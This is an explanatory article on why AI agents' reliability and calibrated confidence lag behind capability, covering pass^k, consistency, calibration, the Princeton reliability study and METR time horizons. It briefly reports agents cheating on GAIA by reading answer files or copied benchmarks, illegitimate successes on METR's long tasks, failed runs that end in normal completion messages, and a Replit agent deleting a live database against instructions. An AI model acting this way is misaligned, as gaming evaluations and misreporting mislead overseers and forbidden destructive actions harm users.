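# Why reliability and calibrated confidence lag behind capability in AI agents

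## What reliability and calibrated confidence mean

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a spreadsheet. It makes lasting changes, such as booking a flight, repairing software or adding an entry to a ledger. Agents built on the models of 2026 can finish difficult tasks of this kind. But the same agent often fails when given the same task a second time, and its stated confidence is a poor indicator of which results are wrong.

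Capability is what an agent can do at least some of the time. Reliability is how dependably it does those things. A reliable agent gets the same result when a task is repeated or conditions change slightly, and its failures are ones that users can foresee and that do limited damage. Confidence is the probability of success that the model outputs directly or that someone infers from its outputs.

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the agent as the model together with its surrounding software, so the same model in different software counts as a different agent. The guide also separates what an agent reports from what it has done. An agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. Two runs at the same task may end differently, because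 language models choose their words partly at random and a small difference early in a run can change the steps that follow. The figure usually reported is the success rate, the share of runs that reach the required outcome.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents take the same 100 tasks. Agent A succeeds every time on 80 of them and never on the other 20. Agent B has an 80% chance of success on every task. Both have a success rate of 80%, so a buyer can't tell them apart by that figure.

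Two other measures distinguish the two agents. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs at a task succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its runs are independent, then pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k and pass^k is p^k. For agent B, pass@5 is 1 − 0.2^5, about 99.97%, and pass^5 is 0.8^5, about 33%. Repeating a task doesn't change agent A's result.

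| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 80% | 80% |
| pass@5 | 80% | 99.97% |
| pass^5 | 80% | 33% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Milletarì and Kundu (2026) point out in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that an evaluator has to calculate pass^k for each task before averaging across tasks. Raising agent A's overall 80% success rate to the fifth power would give 33%, but its true pass^5 is 80%.

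Outcome consistency, in the last row, is a score from 0 to 1 for how consistently repeated runs of the same task succeed or fail. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, a Princeton study, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compute it as (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average over tasks. The score is 0 when half the runs succeed and 1 when they all succeed or all fail. On one class of tasks in *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on multi-stage analytical work, failures recurred from attempt to attempt, and 11 of the 13 agents did not get any of those tasks right in all three runs. A consistency score is therefore of little use on its own.

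For a user, the main difference between A and B is whether experience can show which jobs the agent will fail. If agent A cannot process refunds on gift cards, a shop finds this out quickly and gives those refunds to a person. The shop can't plan around agent B's failures in this way, because any job may be the one in five that goes wrong. Trying again is useless with A but helps with B, provided that someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

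Real agents come close to both types. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking, updating an insurance claim or giving an employee access to an application. Each model attempted each task 20 times, and a program compared the final database with the required one. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 58.3% of its runs and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 in 57.4%, a gap well inside the margin of error. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) sorts tasks into those that an agent solves consistently, inconsistently or never. Sorted this way, the two models' results differ widely. GPT-6 Astra passed all 20 runs on 231 tasks, failed all 20 on 147 and gave mixed results on 129. Kimi-K3 passed all 20 on only 68 tasks, failed all 20 on only 31 and gave mixed results on 408. Kimi-K3 therefore succeeded at least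 once on more tasks than GPT-6 Astra (476 against 360), but it was consistently successful on far fewer.

An agent with a true success probability of 95% would still pass 20 out of 20 runs about 36% of the time, so even a perfect record over 20 runs doesn't prove that an agent will always succeed.

A rise in the success rate is also ambiguous, since the agent may be succeeding at new tasks or succeeding more consistently at old ones. Milletarì and Kundu compared the open model Qwen3.8-27B before and after extra training that rewarded successful runs on business tasks. Its success rate rose by 4 to 15 percentage points in each of five business areas. Its pass@20 barely changed, while its pass^k figures rose. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent at tasks it could already do sometimes.

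### Why a good demonstration can precede poor daily use

Suppose a vendor runs agent B five times on a task and shows a customer the best run. The demonstration succeeds 99.97% of the time. The customer then buys the agent and gives it five jobs every morning, running each job once. All five succeed on about one morning in three. The vendor may not have meant to mislead anyone. A developer who tries again after a failed run and keeps the recording that worked has selected the best of several runs without realizing it.

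One unselected run is only slightly better evidence, because agent B passes a single test four times out of five. *AgentWorld* (2026), a framework for testing agents that search for information, describes it as a common mistake to run a task once, see it succeed and declare the agent ready. Researchers make a similar mistake. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), many papers report the success rate as their only measure, too often from a single run, and rarely state how many runs they used.

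The gap between solving a task at least once (pass@k) and solving it every time (pass^k) can be large even over a few attempts. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, pass@3 scores are two to three times as high as pass^3 scores.

More runs do not make up for too few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs of each of 20 tasks of varying difficulty. Treating the 400 results as independent would give a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the success rate. The correct figure was 7.3 points, because the 20 tasks were a small sample of all the tasks the agent might meet.

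pass@k comes from code generation, where a developer can ask for many candidate programs, run automatic tests on them and keep whichever passes. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k for customer service, where each customer gets one run and nobody can pick the best of several. In the benchmark, a language model played the customer of a shop or an airline, and a program checked the database at the end of the conversation. GPT-4o, then a leading model, succeeded in about 61% of runs on the shop's tasks, but its pass^8 was about 25%.

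If GPT-4o had had the same 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been 0.61^8, or about 2%. The measured 25% means that it did some tasks correctly nearly every time, as agent A does, and behaved like agent B on many others. Yao and colleagues named tax among the harder fields for later tests.

The estimate of pass^k for a task with c successes in n runs is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k runs from all n. With eight successes in ten runs, the estimate of pass^2 is 28/45, or 62%. Squaring the observed 80% success rate gives 64%, but this method is slightly too high on average because it can count the same successful run twice.

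### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

Most of Agent B's failures are hard to see, which makes the agent much harder to work with. Li and colleagues examined nearly 80,000 failed runs by 12 models and found that in 81% of them the agent had changed some record and then finished normally, with a closing message and no open question. The job looked complete to anyone who read only the last message or checked only that the agent had done something. The agent's own confidence could help reveal these failures if it tends to be lower when a run has failed.

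An agent is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, 80% of the results it gives 80% confidence should be correct. Discrimination is the ability to give higher confidence to successes than to failures. An agent can have one without the other. If an agent is right on 80% of its runs and reports 80% confidence after every run, it is perfectly calibrated, but the user can't tell which results are wrong. An agent that reports 99% for every correct result and 95% for every wrong one is poorly calibrated, because its confidence in the wrong results is far too high, but a user who notices the pattern can separate right from wrong results without error.

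In a small example, an agent produces five results, of which the first four are right and the last is wrong. One set of confidence figures is the same for all five results, and the other varies. Squared error, one of the standard measures, is the squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, with a right result counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0.

| Result | Outcome | Flat confidence | Squared error | Varied confidence | Squared error |
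|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Right (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 3 | Right (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 4 | Right (1) | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 |
| 5 | Wrong (0) | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across groups of results with similar confidence, weighted by group size. The flat figures form one group with a confidence of 0.8 and a success rate of 0.8, so their error is 0. The varied figures form two groups. All three results at 0.9 were right, and one of the two at 0.6 was right, so each group has a gap of 0.1. Their weighted average is therefore 0.1, which is worse than the flat figures' error of 0.

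AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures discrimination. It is the probability that a random success got higher confidence than a random failure, with a tie counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect sorting, and 0.5 means sorting no better than chance. Four successes and one failure make four success-failure pairs. Under the flat figures, all four pairs are ties, so AUROC is 0.5. Under the varied figures, the success has the higher confidence in three pairs and the fourth is a tie, so AUROC is 3.5/4, or 0.875.

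The Brier score is the mean squared error in the bottom row of the table, and lower is better. It reflects both calibration and discrimination, which is why the varied figures score better, at 0.11 against 0.16, despite their worse calibration. It also rewards honesty, because the expected score is best when the stated confidence equals the true chance of success. If that chance is 80%, stating 0.8 gives an expected score of 0.16, while stating 1.0 gives 0.20.

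The varied figures are more useful to a reviewer who has time to check only two of the five results. The reviewer would pick the two at 0.6 and be sure to find the error. With the flat figures, the reviewer would have to pick two at random and would find the error 40% of the time.

Five results are enough to show the arithmetic but far too few to judge an agent. Expected calibration error in particular depends on how the results are grouped, so a published value means little unless the grouping and the number of results are also reported. Some studies also reverse the scales. Rabanser and colleagues, for example, subtract both expected calibration error and the Brier score from 1 so that higher is better throughout.

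Calibration and discrimination also diverge in experiments. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that asking an agent for its confidence before a run tended to give better discrimination than a standard review afterwards, while telling it to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

Being right often, being right every time and knowing when one is wrong are separate properties, and each suits a different use. A success rate of 80% may be good enough for drafts that a person will rewrite anyway. Work that nobody checks needs a high pass^k, especially when one wrong figure spoils the whole product, as in a tax return. When a person can check only part of the work, an agent's value depends heavily on discrimination. Of 100 results from agent B, about 20 are wrong. With perfect discrimination, a reviewer could find them by checking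 the 20 results with the lowest confidence, but if every result has the same 80% confidence, the reviewer has to check all 100 to find them all.

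## Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

In a Princeton study, Rabanser and colleagues measured these properties in 15 models released between March 2024 and May 2026. Accuracy, their word for the success rate, rose steeply. Reliability improved only a little, and some parts of it hardly changed. The version published at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning adds newer models and corrects a formula from an earlier preprint.

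### Four dimensions

Rabanser and colleagues started from industries where failures can kill people, including aviation, nuclear power, rail signaling and car manufacturing. Engineers in these fields use different terms and standards, but they ask much the same four questions about a system. The researchers turned these questions into twelve scores from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Dimension | Question | What the scores measure |
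|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way each time? | Agreement between runs in outcome, kinds of action, order of actions, and cost |
| Robustness | Does it keep working when conditions change? | Accuracy kept when tools fail, data formats change, or the user words the request differently |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it will fail? | Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score |
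| Safety | How much harm do its failures do? | Share of runs that break no rule, and severity when one does |

Safety here covers only damage done during ordinary work, such as deleting the wrong file, and not deliberate attacks on the agent. The overall reliability score is the plain average of the first three dimensions. The researchers keep safety separate because an average would hide the risk from an agent that is harmless 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage in the remaining 1%.

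Traditional reliability engineering defines reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. In aircraft certification, for example, the target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Rabanser and colleagues don't attempt such a figure for agents. There is no agreement on whether an agent has failed if it gets the right result by breaking a rule, and nobody can list all the requests and web pages it will encounter.

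Reliability engineers are less willing to give up the traditional standard. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) agree that average benchmark accuracy measures only capability. But they argue that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions, and evidence from the exact configuration in use. That evidence may no longer apply when someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool. By this standard, the Princeton scores are useful for comparing agents, but a company can't use them to determine how often an agent will fail in its own work.

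### How the researchers tested the agents

Six of the models came from OpenAI, five from Anthropic and four from Google. The study tested each on two benchmarks, GAIA and the airline part of τ-bench. GAIA consists of questions that people usually answer correctly but that require an agent to browse the web, read files and combine several facts. The study used 165 of them, each with one exact answer. In the airline tasks, the agent changes bookings and issues refunds for a simulated customer. Other researchers had found errors, such as wrong answer keys, in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used the other 26.

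According to the paper, each agent attempted each task five times under unchanged conditions. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

- **Wording.** GPT-4o rewrote each instruction in five ways that imitated hurried users, with abbreviations, typing errors and sentence fragments, while keeping all the information.
- **Faults.** Software interfered with a fifth of the tool calls, imitating timeouts, server errors and lost connections.
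- **Formats.** Field names and data formats changed while their meaning stayed the same. A departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, for instance.

A robustness score is the accuracy under changed conditions divided by the accuracy under normal ones, capped at 1. For the predictability scores, each agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100 after finishing a task. GPT-4o read the records of the runs and judged whether the agent had broken a rule and, if so, how seriously.

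### Deriving outcome consistency

The formula for outcome consistency comes from the variance of repeated results. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs at a task, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the variance is p(1 − p). It is zero when all the runs agree. It reaches its maximum of 0.25 when half of them succeed. Dividing by that maximum gives 4p(1 − p), and subtracting the result from 1 gives

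1 − 4p(1 − p) = 1 − 4p + 4p² = (2p − 1)².

For a task solved in 80% of runs, the variance is 0.16, which is 64% of the maximum, so the consistency is 0.36. The score is low because two runs picked at random agree with a probability of only 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, compared with 50% for an agent that succeeds half the time. Since 50% agreement scores 0 and full agreement scores 1, 68% agreement scores 0.36.

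The preprint used a different formula that gave every task with mixed results a score of 0, so four successes in five runs scored the same as an even split. Four outside readers noticed the mistake, according to the study's public dashboard, Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Consistency figures from the preprint therefore cannot be compared with the final ones.

The corrected score is also biased upward when there are few runs, because a few runs may agree by luck. Agent B from the earlier example has a true consistency of 0.36, but its score would average about 0.49 with five runs per task and about 0.57 with three. The published scores therefore somewhat overstate the agents' consistency.

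### Accuracy rose faster than consistency

This table shows how unevenly the scores moved for three of the models. The GAIA figures come from Princeton University's *Benchmark* page for GAIA, and the τ-bench figures come from Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku. Calibration here is 1 minus the expected calibration error.

| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
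|---|---|---|---|
| **GAIA** | | | |
| Accuracy | 12.9% | 33.2% | 62.8% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.91 |
| Calibration | 0.38 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| AUROC | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| **τ-bench, 26 tasks** | | | |
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Robustness to rewording | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
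| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| AUROC | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |

On GAIA, GPT-5.5 answered nearly twice as many questions correctly as GPT-5.2, yet its outcome consistency was almost the same. A consistency score of 0.60 means the model gave both right and wrong answers across the runs on between 42% and 63% of the questions. Claude 3 Haiku, the oldest and weakest of the 15 models, has one of the highest consistency scores on GAIA because it repeatedly failed the same questions.

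Four other strong agents were less variable than GPT-5.5, scoring 0.83 or 0.84 for outcome consistency on GAIA, with accuracy between 68.5% and 79.2%. Even at 0.84, at least a sixth of the questions had mixed results.

The τ-bench scores are based on very little data. They match three runs of each of the 26 tasks, or 78 runs per model, and can't come from the five complete runs that the paper describes. GPT-5.5's accuracy of 79.5% is 62 successes in 78 runs, and its consistency score corresponds to mixed results on five tasks. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six. The apparent gain in consistency, from 0.80 for GPT-5.2 to 0.83 for GPT-5.5, therefore reflects a difference of one task.

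Agents also vary in how they reach a result. They tended to use the same kinds of action from run to run, with average scores between 0.77 and 0.90 across the 15 agents, but varied more in the order of those actions (0.58 to 0.78). This makes an agent's work harder to audit, since a reviewer can't expect the same steps in the same order. Costs also varied between runs. GPT-5.5 scored 0.61 for consistent use of resources on GAIA, which corresponds to a typical standard deviation of about half the average cost.

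### Rewording did more damage than broken tools

When the researchers injected faults, 14 of the 15 agents kept at least 95% of their GAIA accuracy. The other, GPT-5.2, lost 38% of its accuracy. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that most agents handle technical failures well, but the test was mild. In the published pseudocode, the test software itself retries a faulty call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments ran this way, only about 2% of all calls ended in a failure that the agent had to handle.

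Rewording had a larger effect on several models. GPT-5.2 lost 27% of its accuracy on GAIA when the same instructions were worded differently, and GPT-5.5 lost 9%. Across the 15 agents, GAIA scores on this test range from 0.66 to 1.00. Most of the leading models lost little on τ-bench. According to the researchers, this is because an airline request has a narrow set of valid actions however the customer phrases it, whereas a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can send the agent into a different series of web searches.

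Users rarely phrase the same request exactly the same way twice, so a test that repeats an identical instruction leaves out the variation in wording that occurs in ordinary use.

### Better calibration, uneven discrimination

Calibration improved clearly over the two years. Early models expressed high confidence in tasks they then failed, while the confidence of recent models, particularly Anthropic's, was closer to their actual success rates. Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident on GAIA, but all the agents remained overconfident on τ-bench.

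Rabanser and colleagues suggest that developers' later stages of training have made models less overconfident, but rising accuracy could also explain part of the change. An agent that always reports 90% confidence becomes better calibrated when its success rate rises from 60% to 80%, even though its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, calibration error fell by 16 percentage points while accuracy rose by 19, so the gain in accuracy alone could account for the whole improvement.

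Discrimination does not improve automatically in this way. It generally rose on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and it fell for some of the newest models, including GPT-5.5. The researchers checked whether accepting only an agent's most confident results would raise accuracy. For most agents on τ-bench, this helped no more than accepting results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. The airline customer in τ-bench gives the agent some feedback during the conversation, which may help newer models notice a problem. An agent browsing the web for a GAIA answer gets no such feedback.

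### Fewer violations, but wrong amounts persist

Models improved most at following the rules on τ-bench. GPT-4o, acting as judge, found at least one violation in 50 of Claude 3 Haiku's 78 runs, in 4 of GPT-5.2's and in 5 of GPT-5.5's. The rules required the agent to check the customer's identity, make only authorized changes, resist pressure to make exceptions to the airline's policy, and charge or refund the correct amount. Wrong amounts were the most common violation across the models.

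The paper describes most violations as low to moderate in severity, but the detailed scores for GPT-5.5 and Claude 3 Haiku average above medium. On a scale where a low-severity violation counts 0.25, a medium one 0.5 and a high one 1, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.6 and Claude 3 Haiku 0.7. GPT-5.5 had only five violations, so its average could easily change with more runs.

Severity matters most when an action is hard to reverse. The researchers cite a 2025 incident in which a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a live company database despite instructions forbidding it. In an accuracy score, that run would count as one failure, the same as a run that saved a file in the wrong folder.

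### Why identical inputs produce different runs

A language model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or word fragment and then choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable option, so the same input should in principle give the same output every time. Rabanser and colleagues set the temperature to zero wherever they could, but the runs still differed.

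They attribute the remaining variation to how computers do arithmetic. A computer stores numbers with limited precision and rounds after each step, so the order of additions can change a sum. Suppose a machine keeps only three digits. Adding 0.4 to 100 gives 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A model's calculations involve an enormous number of additions, and their order can depend on how the processor schedules its work and how many other users' requests the server is handling.

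These differences are tiny and usually change nothing, but when two options are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse their order. In a chat, this may slightly change a phrase. An agent may type a different search query, open a different page and continue from different information, so the two runs differ more with each step.

Some randomness remained in the experiments. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran on their providers' default settings. The simulated customer's replies in τ-bench can vary, and so can the live websites that GAIA depends on. Many companies use higher temperatures because these can improve accuracy, and the researchers warn that the scores from their experiments may overestimate the reliability those companies will see.

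Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and were sometimes less consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a larger model can solve a problem in more ways and so has more ways to diverge, but they did not test this explanation. Part of the pattern follows from the formula, because a model that fails nearly every task is bound to be consistent. When a model goes from never solving a task to sometimes solving it, it becomes more capable but less consistent. For an agent with Claude 3 Haiku's 12.9% accuracy on GAIA, outcome consistency can't fall below 0.55, however its successes are spread over the questions. At GPT-5.5's accuracy, it can fall to 0.07.

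### How much of the error is random

Accuracy and outcome consistency together show how much of an agent's error comes from chance variation between runs. For a task with success rate p, the failure rate can be split into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p).

The first part is systematic error, which reflects how far the agent's average result falls short of success. The second is random error, the variance from run to run. Agent A always fails the same tasks, so it has only systematic error. Agent B's failure rate of 0.2 consists of 0.04 systematic and 0.16 random error, so 80% of its error is random.

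By this split, the random share of error in the Princeton scores on GAIA is about 5% for Claude 3 Haiku, 16% for GPT-5.2 and 27% for GPT-5.5. For the four steadier agents on GAIA, the share is between 13% and 19%. On τ-bench, the shares for the same three models are 8%, 13% and 21%. These figures are all underestimates, because a few runs don't capture the full variation.

Most of the error is therefore systematic even in the strongest agents, but in these three models the random share grew as accuracy rose.

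### What could change the scores

GAIA and τ-bench cover a small part of the work that companies give to agents, and their reliability rankings differ. GPT-5.5 ranks second of the 15 agents for overall reliability on τ-bench but eighth on GAIA, so a buyer could reach different conclusions depending on the benchmark.

Each benchmark also used only one scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. A different scaffold can change the results a great deal. Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, run by the same research group, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 did far better on CORE-Bench, another agent benchmark, after the researchers switched it to the scaffold from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and corrected a few grading errors. They then declared CORE-Bench solved.

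The GAIA scaffold also had faults, which the researchers fixed before the final version. A missing software component had made the agent fail every task that involved an Excel file. This failure was perfectly consistent and had nothing to do with the model. Agents could also cheat by reading the correct answer from a file they had access to, and some went straight to websites that host copies of the benchmark. According to Princeton University, the team removed the answers from the file and blocked common sites of this kind.

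Faulty answer keys distort measures of predictability in particular. An agent that solves a task correctly and reports high confidence looks overconfident if the key is wrong. When Rabanser and colleagues compared all 50 airline tasks with the 26 clean ones, calibration improved more than any other measure on the clean set. Consistency did not generally improve, so faulty keys can't explain why agents' results vary across runs of the same task.

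The overall reliability score depends on how its parts are weighted. It gives consistency, predictability and robustness a third each and excludes accuracy. One agent that answered only 25.7% of GAIA questions correctly scores 0.82, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 0.79. High robustness scores raise nearly every agent's average and leave little room for improvement, which is one reason the overall trend looks flat. The researchers advise users to look at the individual scores. They note that high consistency would be a fault in a brainstorming tool, because users want different ideas each time.

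### Does enough capability make reliability redundant?

A perfect agent would always be consistent and could truthfully report 100% confidence every time. Separate work on reliability might therefore seem unnecessary if models keep improving.

Rabanser and colleagues accept the argument at the limit of perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from it. Under the formula for outcome consistency, an agent with 80% accuracy can have a consistency anywhere from 0.36 to 1, so its accuracy is a poor guide to its consistency. The minimum rises to 0.81 at 95% accuracy and 0.96 at 99%, so accuracy leaves little room for inconsistency only when it is close to 100%. The researchers add that the field keeps designing harder benchmarks, which will keep measured accuracy below that level for the foreseeable future.

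That last point is weaker for a company automating a fixed job. An airline's refund requests don't get harder as models improve, so an agent may approach the limit on routine work even while its benchmark scores stay well below it.

The study's data also partly support the objection. The six agents with the highest overall reliability, averaged over both benchmarks, are also the six most accurate, and the least accurate agent is the least reliable. Part of this link comes from how the scores are calculated, since a confident agent becomes better calibrated simply by being right more often. But the data do not suggest that developers must trade accuracy for reliability. The evidence for a lag comes from outcome consistency and discrimination, where agents of similar accuracy differ widely and newer models are not dependably better.

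Models released after the Princeton tests show a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same success rate on Li and colleagues' business tasks. But GPT-6 Astra's runs all gave the same result on 75% of the tasks, so its outcome consistency was at least 0.75, while Kimi-K3's runs did so on only 20%.

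## How errors add up over long tasks

One uncorrected mistake can spoil the result of a long task. If a task has n independent steps and each succeeds with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability p^n. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time. This is the same arithmetic as for pass^k, applied to the steps of one task instead of repeated runs.

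| Success per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | Length at which half of runs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | under 0.01% | about 0 | 7 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column is calculated by solving p^n = s for n, which gives n = ln(s)/ln(p), with s set to 0.5. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of short questions, but it makes the task an agent can manage ten times longer. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down while the length of task that models can finish is still growing exponentially.

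### What the formula leaves out

Agents can often recover from mistakes, which the formula doesn't account for. A coding agent, for example, can run its program, see an error message and fix the bug. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of its steps but finds and corrects nine out of ten of them. Only 0.1% of steps then leave a lasting error, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%, the same gain as if the agent had made a tenth as many mistakes and corrected none.

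The formula also assumes that all tasks are equally hard. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes on the easy half of its jobs and gets 98% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 99% per step, but it completes 57% of its 100-step jobs, compared with the 37% predicted by multiplying the average step accuracy.

Other omissions make the formula overestimate the chance of success. An early mistake can make later steps wrong even if the agent carries them out perfectly, as when an error in one month's ledger passes into the next month's opening balance. An agent may also become more likely to make new mistakes after it has made some.

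### Models that make more errors after seeing their own

Sinha and colleagues tested this last possibility with a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. They gave a model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right amount to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong.

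The five largest of the seven open models in the main test were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%, so accuracy on individual turns was falling as the task went on.

Models might become less accurate in a long conversation simply because of its length, so Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to separate this effect from that of past mistakes. They made some records entirely correct, put a chosen share of wrong answers into others, and compared accuracy at turn 100. Even with a correct record, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Language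 models learn to continue text in the most likely way, so a record full of mistakes makes another mistake more likely.

Even large models, with more than 200 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), did worse when the record of earlier turns contained errors, though they were nearly perfect at turn 100 when it was correct. Asking models to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem. Removing the earlier turns from their input reduced it.

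With reasoning turned on, however, the Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 when all their earlier answers were wrong as when all were right. The researchers suggest two explanations: training that rewards correct results may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern, and the models work out each new turn without referring to their earlier answers.

Reasoning also greatly increased how many steps a model could do in a single turn. When Sinha and colleagues asked models for the sum of many words at once, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one mistake in 10,000 steps.

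These results make self-conditioning a weak explanation for the failures of current reasoning models on simple, repetitive work. They are less reassuring about real tasks, where an agent can't ignore its earlier work because its mistakes may be in files and databases it has to use. Sinha and colleagues also report self-conditioning in agents on more realistic benchmarks, including GAIA, and note that their addition task lacks many sources of error found in real work.

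### Measuring tasks by human working time

Real tasks don't divide naturally into equal steps, so researchers need another way to measure length. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, uses the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate. For example, an agent with a 50% horizon of two hours is expected to succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the agent itself may need only a few minutes.

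METR (2026), in an analysis of its modeling assumptions, describes a suite of about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. Most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Paid professionals attempt the tasks, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. If it has no usable time for a task, researchers estimate one. Each agent then attempts each task several times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results:

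probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β controls how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate.

Like any success rate, a time horizon is an average, so it doesn't show how consistently an agent performs a particular task. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

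METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The percentage adjustments in its analysis imply an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that needed judgment. When METR asked the models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful.

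Horizon estimates are imprecise even within the older suite. METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes when the small share of public tasks is excluded. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times had a systematic error as large as the normal variation between people. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, so the rate of growth is better established than the horizon of any one model.

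Success on long tasks can also be overstated. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), a secondary source, reports that for tasks longer than eight hours, METR's reviewers found at least 16% of the runs scored as successes to be illegitimate and rejected them. Horizons also vary by type of work. METR's 2026 note on the limits of the measure reports that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

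### Ord's constant-hazard model

The philosopher Toby Ord noticed that METR's results resembled radioactive decay. Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed in May 2025 that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, however far into the task it is. The chance of failing in the next stretch, given no failure so far, is the hazard rate. If it is constant, success falls exponentially with length:

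probability of success = 0.5^(t/h).

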